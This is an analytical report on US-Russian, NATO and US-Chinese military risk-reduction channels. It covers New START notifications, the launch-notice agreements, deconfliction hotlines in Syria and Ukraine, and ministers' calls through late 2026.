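New START accounted for about four-fifths of everything the American centre sent, but only about a quarter of the notices it received in 2022 (891 of roughly 3,460). The share received was smaller because two European arrangements on conventional forces, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, have dozens of members. Washington sends each notice once but receives notices from all the others. These two arrangements brought in about 2,400 messages in 2022, many of them from American allies.

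The purely US-Russian traffic was almost entirely New START. The only other treaties in the 2022 figures that bind just Washington and Moscow are two from the 1970s on nuclear explosions. They produced eight messages in each direction every year, so New START made up about 99% of the notices that the United States sent under treaties with Russia alone. (The launch agreement of 1988 has no row in the data. The centre probably counted launch notices under New START, which required them as well.)

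Both sides sent more New START notices in 2022, the first year of the war, than in 2021, and Russia's total rose by nearly a third. (Gottemoeller and Zhukov give the same counts for "2022–23", so the figures may follow the treaty's year, which started each February.) Each government kept reporting the movements of its missiles and bombers to the other much as before, even while the Kremlin was making veiled nuclear threats and the two presidents were not speaking.

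### New START stops

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and took effect on 5 February 2011. Besides the notices, it provided for regular data exchanges and inspections at each other's bases.

Russia halted inspections in 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended its participation in the treaty. According to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), Moscow wanted to know how a future arrangement would count British and French weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that Moscow made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers but stopped supplying data on its forces. The United States kept sending its own notices for more than three months, hoping to bring Russia back, and stopped in June 2023.

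If 2022 was a typical year, that decision ended 78% of the American centre's outgoing notices and nearly all of those it sent to Russia under bilateral treaties. The regular tests and the launch notices continued, but launch notices are few because neither country tests many long-range missiles in a year.

The loss soon affected American estimates. In January 2024 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia "likely did not exceed" 1,550 deployed warheads in 2023, but that it could not verify this. The United States had followed Russian forces through notices, data and inspections, and now had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. This loss is less dangerous than the loss of launch notices would be, because a missile leaving its base on a transporter sets off no alarm and analysts have days to work out where it has gone, whereas they have only minutes to assess a missile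 in flight.

Efforts to replace the treaty failed. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, offered talks "without preconditions" in June 2023, and Washington sent a written proposal in September. Moscow replied on 2 December that the idea was "completely inappropriate and absolutely untimely" given the war and the state of relations (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*).

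In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump praised the offer, but Washington never formally replied. "The lack of an answer is also an answer," said Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, two days before the treaty ended, according to Japan Today's *Russia is ready for new world with no nuclear arms limits*.

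New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, explained why the treaty had not been extended again, in a speech included in the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. DiNanno added that Washington would not have wanted another, because the treaty covered neither China's growing arsenal nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. But he acknowledged that the data exchanges and inspections had kept channels open between the two sides.

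In May 2026 Ryabkov said that dialogue with Washington on strategic stability was "closed" unless the United States significantly changed its position. Aris (2026) reports the remark in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*, but the quoted words are about nuclear arms. In October Ryabkov told reporters that there was still no dialogue on arms control, only occasional meetings between senior officials at international events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). On the same day Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the absence of any treaty framework extremely dangerous, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026).

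### The agreements of 1988 and 1989

The 1988 launch agreement did not depend on New START and did not expire with it. On 5 March 2026, a month after the treaty ended, Ryabkov said the agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). In August the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a European research network, described both countries as fulfilling it in its *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The Russian Foreign Ministry said the same month that Russia gives the United States launch notices on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

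Two of these three statements come from the same Russian ministry, which has an interest in looking responsible. But the United States did not contradict them when it had a good chance to. On 11 August it and 40 other governments publicly complained about missile tests without proper notice, but only about tests in the Pacific, where China had just fired a missile. Russia had tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile in May. If Russia had failed to give notice of that launch, the American delegation would have had little reason to leave it out. The 1988 agreement is therefore almost certainly still in force and in use in late 2026.

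The 1989 agreement requires each side to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one large strategic forces exercise involving heavy bombers each calendar year. In October 2022, eight months into the war, the Pentagon said that Russia had given notice of its annual nuclear exercise. For 2026 the main evidence is an interview that Ryabkov gave to the newspaper Izvestia in June. According to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026), he said that understandings on missile launches and large strategic exercises had survived, and that Russia considered them essential and would not give them up. He also said that the hotlines were "functional", but not which lines he meant.

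A Russian exercise in 2026 seems to contradict him. Defense News' *Russia launches unannounced nuclear exercise, including Belarusian launch sites* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 Russia began its largest nuclear exercise in years without public notice, with nearly 65,000 troops, eight strategic nuclear submarines and units of its long-range bomber force. But the agreement requires a private message, which Moscow may have sent. It also covers only one exercise a year, and Russia usually holds its main one in October, so a surprise exercise in May would break the agreement only if Moscow gave Washington notice of no other that year. By Russia's account the 1989 agreement is still in force, but the public record for 2026 does not show whether Russia has used it.

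The test messages also continued after the treaty traffic ended. In 2023, after the suspension, Daniel confirmed that operators were still sending tests and maintenance messages several times a day, and Ryabkov said the two sides were still testing their channels from time to time.

### Thirty minutes before the Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at an aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, but this one carried six loads of inert metal. Peskov said that Moscow had sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). The Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice "briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels". Its spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, said that the United States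 had not changed its nuclear posture, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*.

The 1988 agreement did not require this notice, because it covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and the Oreshnik has a shorter range. But the Pentagon described the Oreshnik as a version of the RS-26, which Russia had tested years earlier as an intercontinental missile, according to Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026). Putin had loosened Russia's published rules on nuclear use in the week of the launch, and Moscow evidently recognised that an American officer who saw the missile rise without warning would have good reason to worry.

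Half an hour was enough for the centres because their staff translate and forward messages at once. The agreement requires 24 hours' notice for a long-range missile, and the notice was probably shorter here because this was an attack. A day's notice of a test does the sender almost no harm, but a day's notice of a strike warns the target if the recipient passes it on, and Washington was helping Ukraine to defend itself. A state that wants to avoid a nuclear misunderstanding without giving up surprise will send its notice late, but early enough to reach the other side's warning staff before the launch.

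It is not clear whether Moscow has done the same since. It fired a second Oreshnik at the Lviv region, near the Polish border, on the night of 8 January 2026, and Long War Journal could not establish whether Washington had received a notice. The US embassy in Kyiv had put out an unusual warning of an air attack a few hours earlier. A Russian notice would explain that, but so would American intelligence. (Gazeta.Ru quotes a Russian reserve officer who takes it for granted that Moscow told Washington and thinks Washington told Kyiv, but he offers only his opinion.)

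According to Radio Svoboda's *СМИ*, two Ukrainian outlets, each citing an unnamed source, reported in June 2026 that Russia had warned the United States of a possible Oreshnik strike between 11 and 14 June and that Washington had passed the warning to Kyiv. No strike appears to have followed, since Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, still counted three strikes in September, the last of them in May. The November 2024 notice remains the only one that both Russia and the United States have confirmed.

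### A centre that never opened

Notices cover planned launches, but they do not help with an unannounced launch or a fault in the other side's own sensors, like the one that confronted Petrov in 1983. To address this, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data from their warning systems. If a missile appeared on a Russian screen but not on the American one, the officers could compare the two on the spot.

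The two militaries had already tried a joint centre. Russian officers spent the New Year of 2000 at a temporary one in Colorado, in case the date change caused errors in either side's warning computers. The permanent centre in Moscow never opened. The two governments could not agree on tax and legal liability, and relations soured before they resolved these questions. After 2022 there was no realistic prospect of reviving the project. Of all the measures against false alarms that Washington and Moscow have agreed on, the Moscow centre would have most helped an officer in Petrov's position.

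### Launch notices among the other powers

Russia has a second agreement on launch notices, signed with China in October 2009. The two countries' defence ministers extended it for ten years in December 2020. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists it as operational, along with the one between India and Pakistan. Russia also uses its centre for notices under two 1990s agreements that limit forces and exercises along China's borders with Russia and three Central Asian states. China has therefore been exchanging routine military notices with Russia for decades, although it is wary of most risk-reduction schemes.

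Most other states that give launch notices do so under the Hague Code of Conduct, which has 145 members, not including China. The code asks members to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, but it sets no clear deadline and does not define exactly which missiles count.

China's missile test of July 2026 took place outside any notification agreement. On 6 July a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). It came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, by Taiwanese estimates. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand but were still unhappy about the test. The US State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little information.

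This led to the complaint of 11 August, the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026), which calls on all countries, particularly nuclear-armed ones, to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches and to state the general class of the missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Washington and Moscow have given each other much of this information since 1988. The Chinese ambassador rejected the request as "political", saying that China's notices had been voluntary and did not oblige it to give any more. Russia also rejected the request as legally unsound and said that it was not among the states concerned because it already had an arrangement with the United States.

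### Linking five nuclear powers

In June 2023 Sullivan proposed that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) should notify each other of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov developed the idea into a plan. The five would start with briefings on how each pair exchanges notices today. Russia and China would describe their formats to the others, who could compare them with the US-Russian ones. The group would then negotiate a single launch agreement. Britain, France and China would set up their own centres, and in time all five would share one technical system. The plan also includes a special format for emergencies. Messages in that format would be rare, so the system would flag them and staff would take them straight to senior officials.

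For launch notices alone, a five-power agreement would add less than the plan suggests. Of the ten pairs among the five countries, six consist of members of the Hague Code, and Russia and China have their own agreement. Only China's pairings with the United States, Britain and France have no arrangement. A five-power agreement would cover these three pairs and give the other five Hague pairs the deadline and fixed format that only the United States and Russia now have. It would do little for the US-Russian pair, which worries people most, because the two countries already have everything it offers. The larger benefit would come from the emergency format, which would give China, Britain and France a staffed channel for unscheduled messages like the one Armitage sent in 2001.

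Politics has blocked the plan so far. Russia refused the American offer of talks in December 2023, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov expected that China would need persuading, because its officials are not used to sending routine messages that nobody senior has checked. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their statement set out no steps, but Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

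Britain and France did not take part in the talks, and the Kremlin says that future strategic talks must take their weapons into account. That demand may delay a treaty on weapon numbers for years, but it need not delay an agreement on launch notices between the United States and China, since Russia's launch-notice agreements with each of those countries are bilateral.

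## Military lines between Russia, the United States and NATO

Launch notices help only with planned launches. Pilots who meet unexpectedly over the Black Sea need something quicker and more local, as does an officer whose troops are under fire from people he cannot identify. *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (Ryan, 2026) describes how Soviet soldiers fired across the Elbe at American troops near Torgau in the last weeks of the Second World War. The American lieutenant had to find a German prisoner who spoke Russian to convince them that his men were not Germans. For more than forty years after the war, each side kept a liaison mission in the other's part of Germany. These small teams of bilingual soldiers reported on troop movements and could talk to the local commander, although a Soviet sentry shot one of the Americans dead in 1985.

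### How a deconfliction line works

Duty officers at the two headquarters answer a deconfliction line, either through an interpreter or in Russian. They tell the other side where their own forces will be and ask about anything that looks odd, but they have no authority to negotiate.

The main line in Syria connected the American air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar with the Russian air base at Hmeimim, on the Syrian coast. In a typical call, an American officer gave the area, time period, altitude range and general purpose of an operation, such as strikes on the Islamic State group. If Russia had aircraft in the same area, the two officers could agree that one side would fly higher or come later. The Americans did not share intelligence or target lists, because Russia was fighting for the Syrian government and might have passed them on to it. Congress has also barred most cooperation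 with the Russian armed forces since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, though it allows talks meant to reduce the risk of conflict. American officers therefore use the word "deconfliction" and avoid "coordination".

The calls have no fixed format, unlike the notices that pass between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An officer can therefore raise something nobody foresaw, but can also get a detail wrong or fail to reach the right person.

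### Rules for ships, aircraft and troops

Two older agreements tell American and Russian forces how to behave when they meet, whether or not a line connects their headquarters.

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments then opened talks, and the US secretary of the navy, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Warner later became a senator and proposed the risk reduction centres with Sam Nunn.

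Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of the other navy's formations and must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Pilots must not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so captains and pilots must judge what is too close. It also provides signals for ships to announce what they are about to do, and a yearly meeting at which the two navies review complaints.

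The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in June 1989, extended the idea to forces of every kind. It covers troops who stray into the other side's territory, lasers that could injure people, interference with command networks, and activity in areas both sides have agreed to treat as sensitive. An annex lists radio frequencies and standard phrases so a lost pilot and a foreign ground controller can understand each other. The two sides must settle any incident without force.

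Both agreements are probably still in force. The naval one renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, the 1989 one has no end date, and neither government is known to have withdrawn. It is less clear whether anyone still uses them. The two navies still held their yearly review in June 2016, two months after a Russian attack aircraft passed within about ten metres of the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. But Ryan writes that relations between the two militaries broke off in 2021, so the admirals' yearly meetings are unlikely to have continued.

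The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, which excludes drones, a gap that matters more every year. Read literally, the agreement's rule against reckless flying near aircraft did not protect the American drone that a Russian fighter hit over the Black Sea in March 2023.

### Syria from 2015 to 2018

Russia gave the United States about an hour's notice that it was entering the Syrian war. On 30 September 2015 a Russian general went to the American embassy in Baghdad and told the staff that Russian aircraft would start bombing shortly and that American aircraft should stay away. On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. The ministries kept the text secret at Russia's request, but the Pentagon said the memorandum required pilots to fly professionally, specified which radio frequencies they should use and set up a telephone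 line on the ground.

The line's worst mistakes came on 17 September 2016, when American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near the city of Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters, and killed dozens. An American inquiry found two failures on the line. Before the attack, an American officer had given the Russians the wrong location for the strikes, so they had no reason to object. Once the bombing began, a Russian officer called to report that the coalition was hitting Syrian troops, but his usual contact was away from the desk, and he waited 27 minutes for him rather than tell the officer who had answered. Fifteen of the 37 strikes took place during the wait. The Americans stopped as soon as they had the message.

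On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Syrian air base of Shayrat in response to a chemical attack. American officers used the line beforehand to warn the Russians working at the base. Moscow then suspended the memorandum. This made sense as retaliation because the United States was flying many more missions over Syria than Russia was, so losing the line put American crews at greater risk and did less harm to Moscow.

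American officials indicated that some contact continued during the suspension, and on 6 May the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Joseph Dunford, and the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, agreed to restore the arrangement in full. Six weeks later an American fighter shot down a Syrian bomber, and Moscow announced a second suspension, complaining that the coalition had not used the line before firing. The coalition said its officers had telephoned the Russians earlier that day to ask them to halt Syrian attacks on its partners. Both accounts could be true, since the call concerned the ground fighting and not the aircraft. Dunford said the next day that officers had talked on the line within the past few hours.

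By early 2018 the two commands were treating the Euphrates as a rough boundary, with Russia and the Syrian government to the west and the Americans and their mainly Kurdish partners to the east. In the first week of February American officers watched several hundred fighters with tanks and artillery gather near a gas plant east of the river, where about thirty American special-operations soldiers were stationed with their partners. They raised the buildup on the line more than once, but on the evening of 7 February the force opened fire on the position. American artillery and aircraft destroyed much of the attacking force over the next few hours. Many of the attackers were Russians employed by Wagner, a private military company. Estimates of the dead range from a few dozen to about 300, and no American was hurt.

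The accounts of what the Russian officers said on the line do not match word for word:

| Who | When | Account of the Russian message |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition spokesman | 8 February 2018 | Russian officers promised not to attack coalition forces in the area |
| Russian Defence Ministry | 8 February | The fighters were Syrian militia who had not cleared their operation with Russian commanders; no Russian servicemen were there |
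| James Mattis, US defence secretary, to the Senate | April | The Russian command "assured us it was not their people" |
| The New York Times, from Pentagon documents and interviews | May | Russian officers said they had no control over the fighters, whom the Americans could hear speaking Russian |

All four can be reconciled if "our people" meant soldiers of the Russian army, which Wagner's men were not. That would make the answer accurate but badly misleading. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officer on the telephone knew it was misleading. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had overheard Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, saying that a Russian minister had approved an attack. If so, somebody in Moscow knew of the attack but may not have told the command in Syria.

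Russia's denial that its citizens were in the column made it much easier for the Americans to fire. Mattis told the senators that once he had the Russian answer, he directed that the force be "annihilated". Had the Russians admitted that their citizens were there, they would also have had to explain why they were not calling them back. The line did keep the Russian air force out of the battle, where its involvement could have led to war between the two states. It could not stop the attack, because Moscow was using Wagner so that it would not have to answer for such fighters.

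Two months later the United States, Britain and France struck Syria again over another chemical attack. Dunford said they had used the line as normal to clear the airspace but had not told the Russians the targets. In December 2024, as rebels closed in on Damascus, the Pentagon said it could still use the line to reach Russian forces in Syria. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell that month, the two militaries have had far less to discuss there.

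### The Ukraine line

The United States asked Russia for a similar line in the first week of the invasion, and the two sides opened it on 1 March 2022. According to Time, it was meant to keep pilots and warships in eastern Europe from firing on each other by mistake, and an official told Stars and Stripes (2022) that its purpose was to prevent "miscalculation, military incidents, and escalation". In the same week the Pentagon postponed a test of an intercontinental missile because Putin had just announced that he was putting his nuclear forces on higher alert. By then the Americans had tried the line, and the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the Russians "did pick up the other end" (The Moscow Times, 2022).

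Nine months later, Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* gave the fullest description of how the line works. It connects the US European Command, which directs American forces in Europe, with the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. A Russian speaker from the American command places a test call from Wiesbaden, Germany, twice a day, and the two sides talk in Russian. By the end of November 2022, the line had carried one real call and, at that rate, more than 500 test calls.

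In that call, the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The official who described it would not say which infrastructure, though Russian troops then held Europe's largest nuclear power plant, at Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine feared that they would blow up the Nova Kakhovka dam. When the line opened, a senior official had said that it was not an "all-purpose complaint line" for registering concerns about Russia's conduct in Ukraine, but its one known use closely resembles that. Planners had pictured other uses, such as responding to a Russian fighter chasing a Ukrainian aircraft into Poland, or evacuating Americans from Russian-occupied territory.

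On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village close to the Ukrainian border, and for some hours many governments suspected Russia. It seemed to be exactly the kind of incident the line was meant for, but Reuters reported that nobody used it. General Mark Milley, who had succeeded Dunford as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the next day that his staff had tried and failed to connect him with Gerasimov. The Americans did not need a Russian explanation, because their own sensors soon suggested that the missile was a stray Ukrainian air-defence weapon.

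A line can therefore work perfectly and still be almost idle. This one is rarely used mainly because President Joe Biden kept American forces out of Ukraine altogether, whereas American and Russian aircraft shared the sky over Syria every day and had to divide it up. The officers have little routine business, and they are too junior to discuss the serious subjects. Alexander Vershbow, a former US ambassador to Moscow, told Reuters that the line suits daily operations, while strategic conversations belong to the top generals. He added that such a line can clarify intentions in a fast-moving situation "where maybe Washington is asleep", which is the best argument for keeping it open.

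### Ministers and chiefs of staff

Calls between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff became the main military channel after the invasion, but they were few. At least ten calls between February 2022 and the end of 2024 are publicly known.

| Date | Who spoke | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2022 | Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, the defence ministers | First call since six days before the invasion; Austin urged a ceasefire |
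| 19 May 2022 | Milley and Gerasimov | First wartime call between the top generals |
| 21 and 23 October 2022 | Austin and Shoigu, twice | Fear of Russian nuclear use; then Russia's claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb" |
| 24 October 2022 | Milley and Gerasimov | The same claim |
| 15 March 2023 | Austin and Shoigu; Milley and Gerasimov | Collision of a Russian fighter with an American drone the day before |
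| 25 June 2024 | Austin and Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor | Deaths on a beach near Sevastopol during a Ukrainian attack with American missiles |
| 12 July 2024 | Austin and Belousov, at Moscow's request | Risk of escalation |
| 27 November 2024 | Charles Brown, Milley's successor, and Gerasimov, at Moscow's request | Russian missile drills at sea, near American ships in the Mediterranean |

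October 2022 was the most dangerous month. In calls on a single day, Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu told his British, French and Turkish counterparts that Ukraine was planning to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Washington, London and Paris jointly rejected the accusation within hours, and Western officials feared that Russia was making it to justify a nuclear strike of its own. The calls did not calm anybody at first, because the Russian message was itself alarming. But they gave US defence secretary Lloyd Austin a direct way to answer, and the journalist Bob Woodward later reported that Austin had already used a call on 21 October to warn Shoigu bluntly against using a nuclear weapon.

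Senior military contact usually follows an incident, as it did after the drone collision of 14 March 2023. Two Russian fighters flew at an American MQ-9 over international waters in the Black Sea, dumped fuel on it and struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. The Pentagon's spokesman said that day that he knew of no contact between the two militaries about the collision. Austin and Milley spoke to their Russian counterparts the next day. The Russian side blamed the Americans for flying in a zone that Moscow had closed for its war and that the United States did not recognise. The calls did not settle the disagreement, but each side learned that the other did not plan to retaliate.

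After that, no minister or chief of staff is known to have called for fifteen months. When the calls resumed in the summer of 2024, Russia asked for two of the next three. AFP's *Russian, U.S. defense chiefs discuss lowering escalation* (2024) placed the July call in the context of Washington's plan to station long-range missiles in Germany. The New York Times later reported a more specific reason: Belousov wanted to ask about a secret Ukrainian operation that Moscow believed the Americans had approved. If that is right, it was one of the better uses of a ministers' call in the war, because Russia asked about a frightening suspicion before acting.

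The US and Russian presidents began to speak again in 2025, and the best-documented military contacts of that year were part of the Ukraine peace talks. In November, for example, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll met a Russian delegation in Abu Dhabi.

### The dialogue agreed in February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the US European Command announced that the US and Russian militaries had agreed to resume high-level dialogue. Its commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, had been in Abu Dhabi for talks between the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The command said the dialogue had been suspended in the autumn of 2021, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*. But *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (Ali, Stewart and Kalia, 2026) places the suspension just before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine,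 and *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks* (Crane) places it shortly after.

These dates fit a list of ten calls only if "dialogue" means something other than calls, and Ryan explains that it does. In the 2000s the European Command's yearly plan for contacts with the Russian military listed about a hundred events, including visits between staff colleges and meetings of service chiefs. Washington cut these back over the years and cancelled the last of them in 2021. Milley and Gerasimov also last met in person that September, in Helsinki. The programme of meetings therefore ended in 2021, but infrequent telephone calls continued, and so did the emergency line, as Ali and colleagues note. A real resumption of dialogue would have to bring back some of the meetings, and Ryan likewise writes that it "demands doing more than just calls between senior officers".

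He expects modest results, partly because the two command structures do not match. Gerasimov is a deputy defence minister and commands every branch of the Russian forces. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and commands nobody. Grynkewich does command forces, and he oversees American training and help for Ukraine, but he has no say over the Pacific or over most nuclear weapons. He has one advantage that Ryan does not dwell on. He is also NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and the American announcement relied on that post as his existing authority to talk to Gerasimov "to avoid miscalculation", Crane reports. (He knows the work, too. In 2023 he ran American air forces in the Middle East and publicly accused Russian pilots of harassing his drones over Syria.)

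There is little evidence that the new dialogue has met. Moscow made no official statement about the agreement at first, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *USA und Russland wollen Militärdialog wieder aufnehmen*. Five weeks later Grynkewich (2026), in *Statement by General Alexus G. Grynkewich*, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a twenty-page account of his command's work. He described military planning for peace monitoring in Ukraine but did not mention the dialogue with Russia. He may have left it out on purpose because it was sensitive, but he had announced it himself, and the statement was a natural place to report progress.

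The next sign came on 10 November 2026, again in Abu Dhabi, at the first three-way talks since February. Grynkewich spoke there of "great progress in the past" in a military dialogue "in a trilateral format" (KIOS, *Russia and Ukraine hold nearly 4 hours of U.S.-mediated talks*, 2026). The Russian team reportedly included the head of military intelligence, Igor Kostyukov, and Yuri Zhigarlovsky, a deputy head of the General Staff directorate that plans operations (Interfax-Ukraine, *Trilateral meeting begins in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

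American and Russian officers have met, with Ukrainians present and a ceasefire on the agenda. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the two militaries, or a call between Grynkewich and Gerasimov. The three-way format suits questions such as who would monitor a front line, but not a near miss between American and Russian aircraft in the Arctic, which is the sort of subject the dialogue seemed meant to cover when it was announced in February. Judging by the public record, the dialogue takes place mostly within the peace talks and may end when they do.

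### NATO and Britain

NATO's political contacts with Russia broke down before the invasion. In October 2021 the alliance expelled eight members of the Russian mission as undeclared intelligence officers. Russia then closed the mission, suspended NATO's military liaison office in Moscow, and told the allies to take urgent matters to its ambassador in Belgium. The NATO-Russia Council, the forum for regular talks, last met in January 2022.

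Russia says an emergency line has survived. On 23 October 2026 Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that the channel existed and that "when necessary, we use it". Three days later the agency quoted his reply to a question about its effectiveness, in which he said that given the state of relations with NATO, people could guess how much demand there was for it (RIA Novosti). This sounds like a claim of frequent use, but he gave no example and did not say which headquarters the line connects. Since NATO's supreme commander is also the American commander in Europe, Grushko may have meant a link that the Americans count as their own.

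At least one recent warning came from a Russian ally instead. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025 and NATO fighters shot some of them down, Belarus had alerted the Polish military that drones were off course. Poland's top general confirmed the warning and said the help had surprised him.

Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called the embassy in Moscow an important channel in an interview published on 10 November 2026, but said he wanted others, above all between the British and Russian militaries, as reported in London Loves Business' *UK seeks military hotline with Moscow to avert ‘risk of miscalculation’*. London had already tried to restore contact with senior defence officials in Moscow, but they had rebuffed it, according to Anews' *London, Moscow need new backchannel to prevent ‘miscalculation,’ says UK defense chief* (2026). A British official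 told the same interviewers that miscalculation now felt like a greater risk than deliberate escalation.

Both governments helped to create this gap. British ministers have mostly avoided direct contact with their Russian counterparts since 2022. In May 2024 London expelled the Russian defence attaché, and Moscow then expelled the British one. Militaries ordinarily use attachés to get messages to each other's headquarters. Moscow has not publicly explained the refusal, but it may also see little reason to oblige London while negotiating with Washington.

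On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile over the Black Sea near a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft carrying up to thirty people. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, raised it with his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and on 10 October the Russian ministry replied that the cause was a technical malfunction. Britain suspended the flights during the eleven days it waited for this explanation, and sent fighters as escorts when it resumed them. The BBC reported a year later that the pilot had misunderstood his ground controller, believed he had permission to fire, and launched two missiles, one of which missed.

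## Channels between Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials have answered American calls less reliably than the Russians on the Ukraine line. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in President Joe Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had tried the hotline to Beijing, it had "just rung in an empty room" for hours. The two governments have plenty of channels, but Chinese officials usually cannot talk until their leaders have decided what to say.

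### From presidents to pilots

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a leaders' line in 1997, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement in April 1998. Little is known about its use. According to press reports from May 1998, the two presidents tried it out in a conversation about India's nuclear tests, but Walker and Facini think nobody has ever used it. The line did not help a year later, when an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three people. Clinton wanted to apologise, but Jiang took about a week to come to the telephone.

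The defence line connects the Pentagon to the Chinese defence ministry. The ministry resisted the idea for years, agreed to it in November 2007 and opened the line in April 2008. In 2015 the two sides added a procedure for telling each other about a military crisis, with audio and video.

Most regular contact happens in meetings. Under a 1998 agreement, naval and air officers review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) gives them common rules for reviewing these encounters, and serves roughly the same purpose as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does for Americans and Russians. Defence officials hold yearly policy talks, and the commander of American forces in the Pacific sometimes speaks to the generals who run China's regional theatre commands.

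| Channel | Started | Who talks | August 2022 to November 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Not suspended | No known use; the presidents meet in person |
| Defence line | 2008 | Ministers and chiefs of staff | Not formally suspended, but Beijing refused calls | Calls resumed December 2023 |
| Defence policy talks | 2006 | Senior defence officials | Cancelled | Resumed January 2024 |
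| Maritime safety talks | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Cancelled | Resumed April 2024 |
| Regional commanders' talks | Irregular | The US Pacific commander and a Chinese theatre commander | Cancelled | Video call September 2024; meeting in Canada 2026 |
| Crisis communication working group | 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | No known meeting | Fourth meeting November 2026 |

### Arranging a call

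To arrange a call between defence ministers, the Pentagon sends a request, usually through its attaché in Beijing, to the Chinese military's Office for International Military Cooperation, saying who wants to talk and about what. The office belongs to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. Senior Chinese officials decide whether to accept, who should take the call and what he may say. Aides on the two sides then agree a time and find interpreters. The telephone circuit reportedly ends at a communications office in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, whose staff decide whether to pass a call on.

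Disputes over rank also delay talks. China's defence minister commands no troops, so in 2021 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission instead. Beijing offered the minister, Wei Fenghe, and the two first spoke in April 2022, fifteen months after Austin took office.

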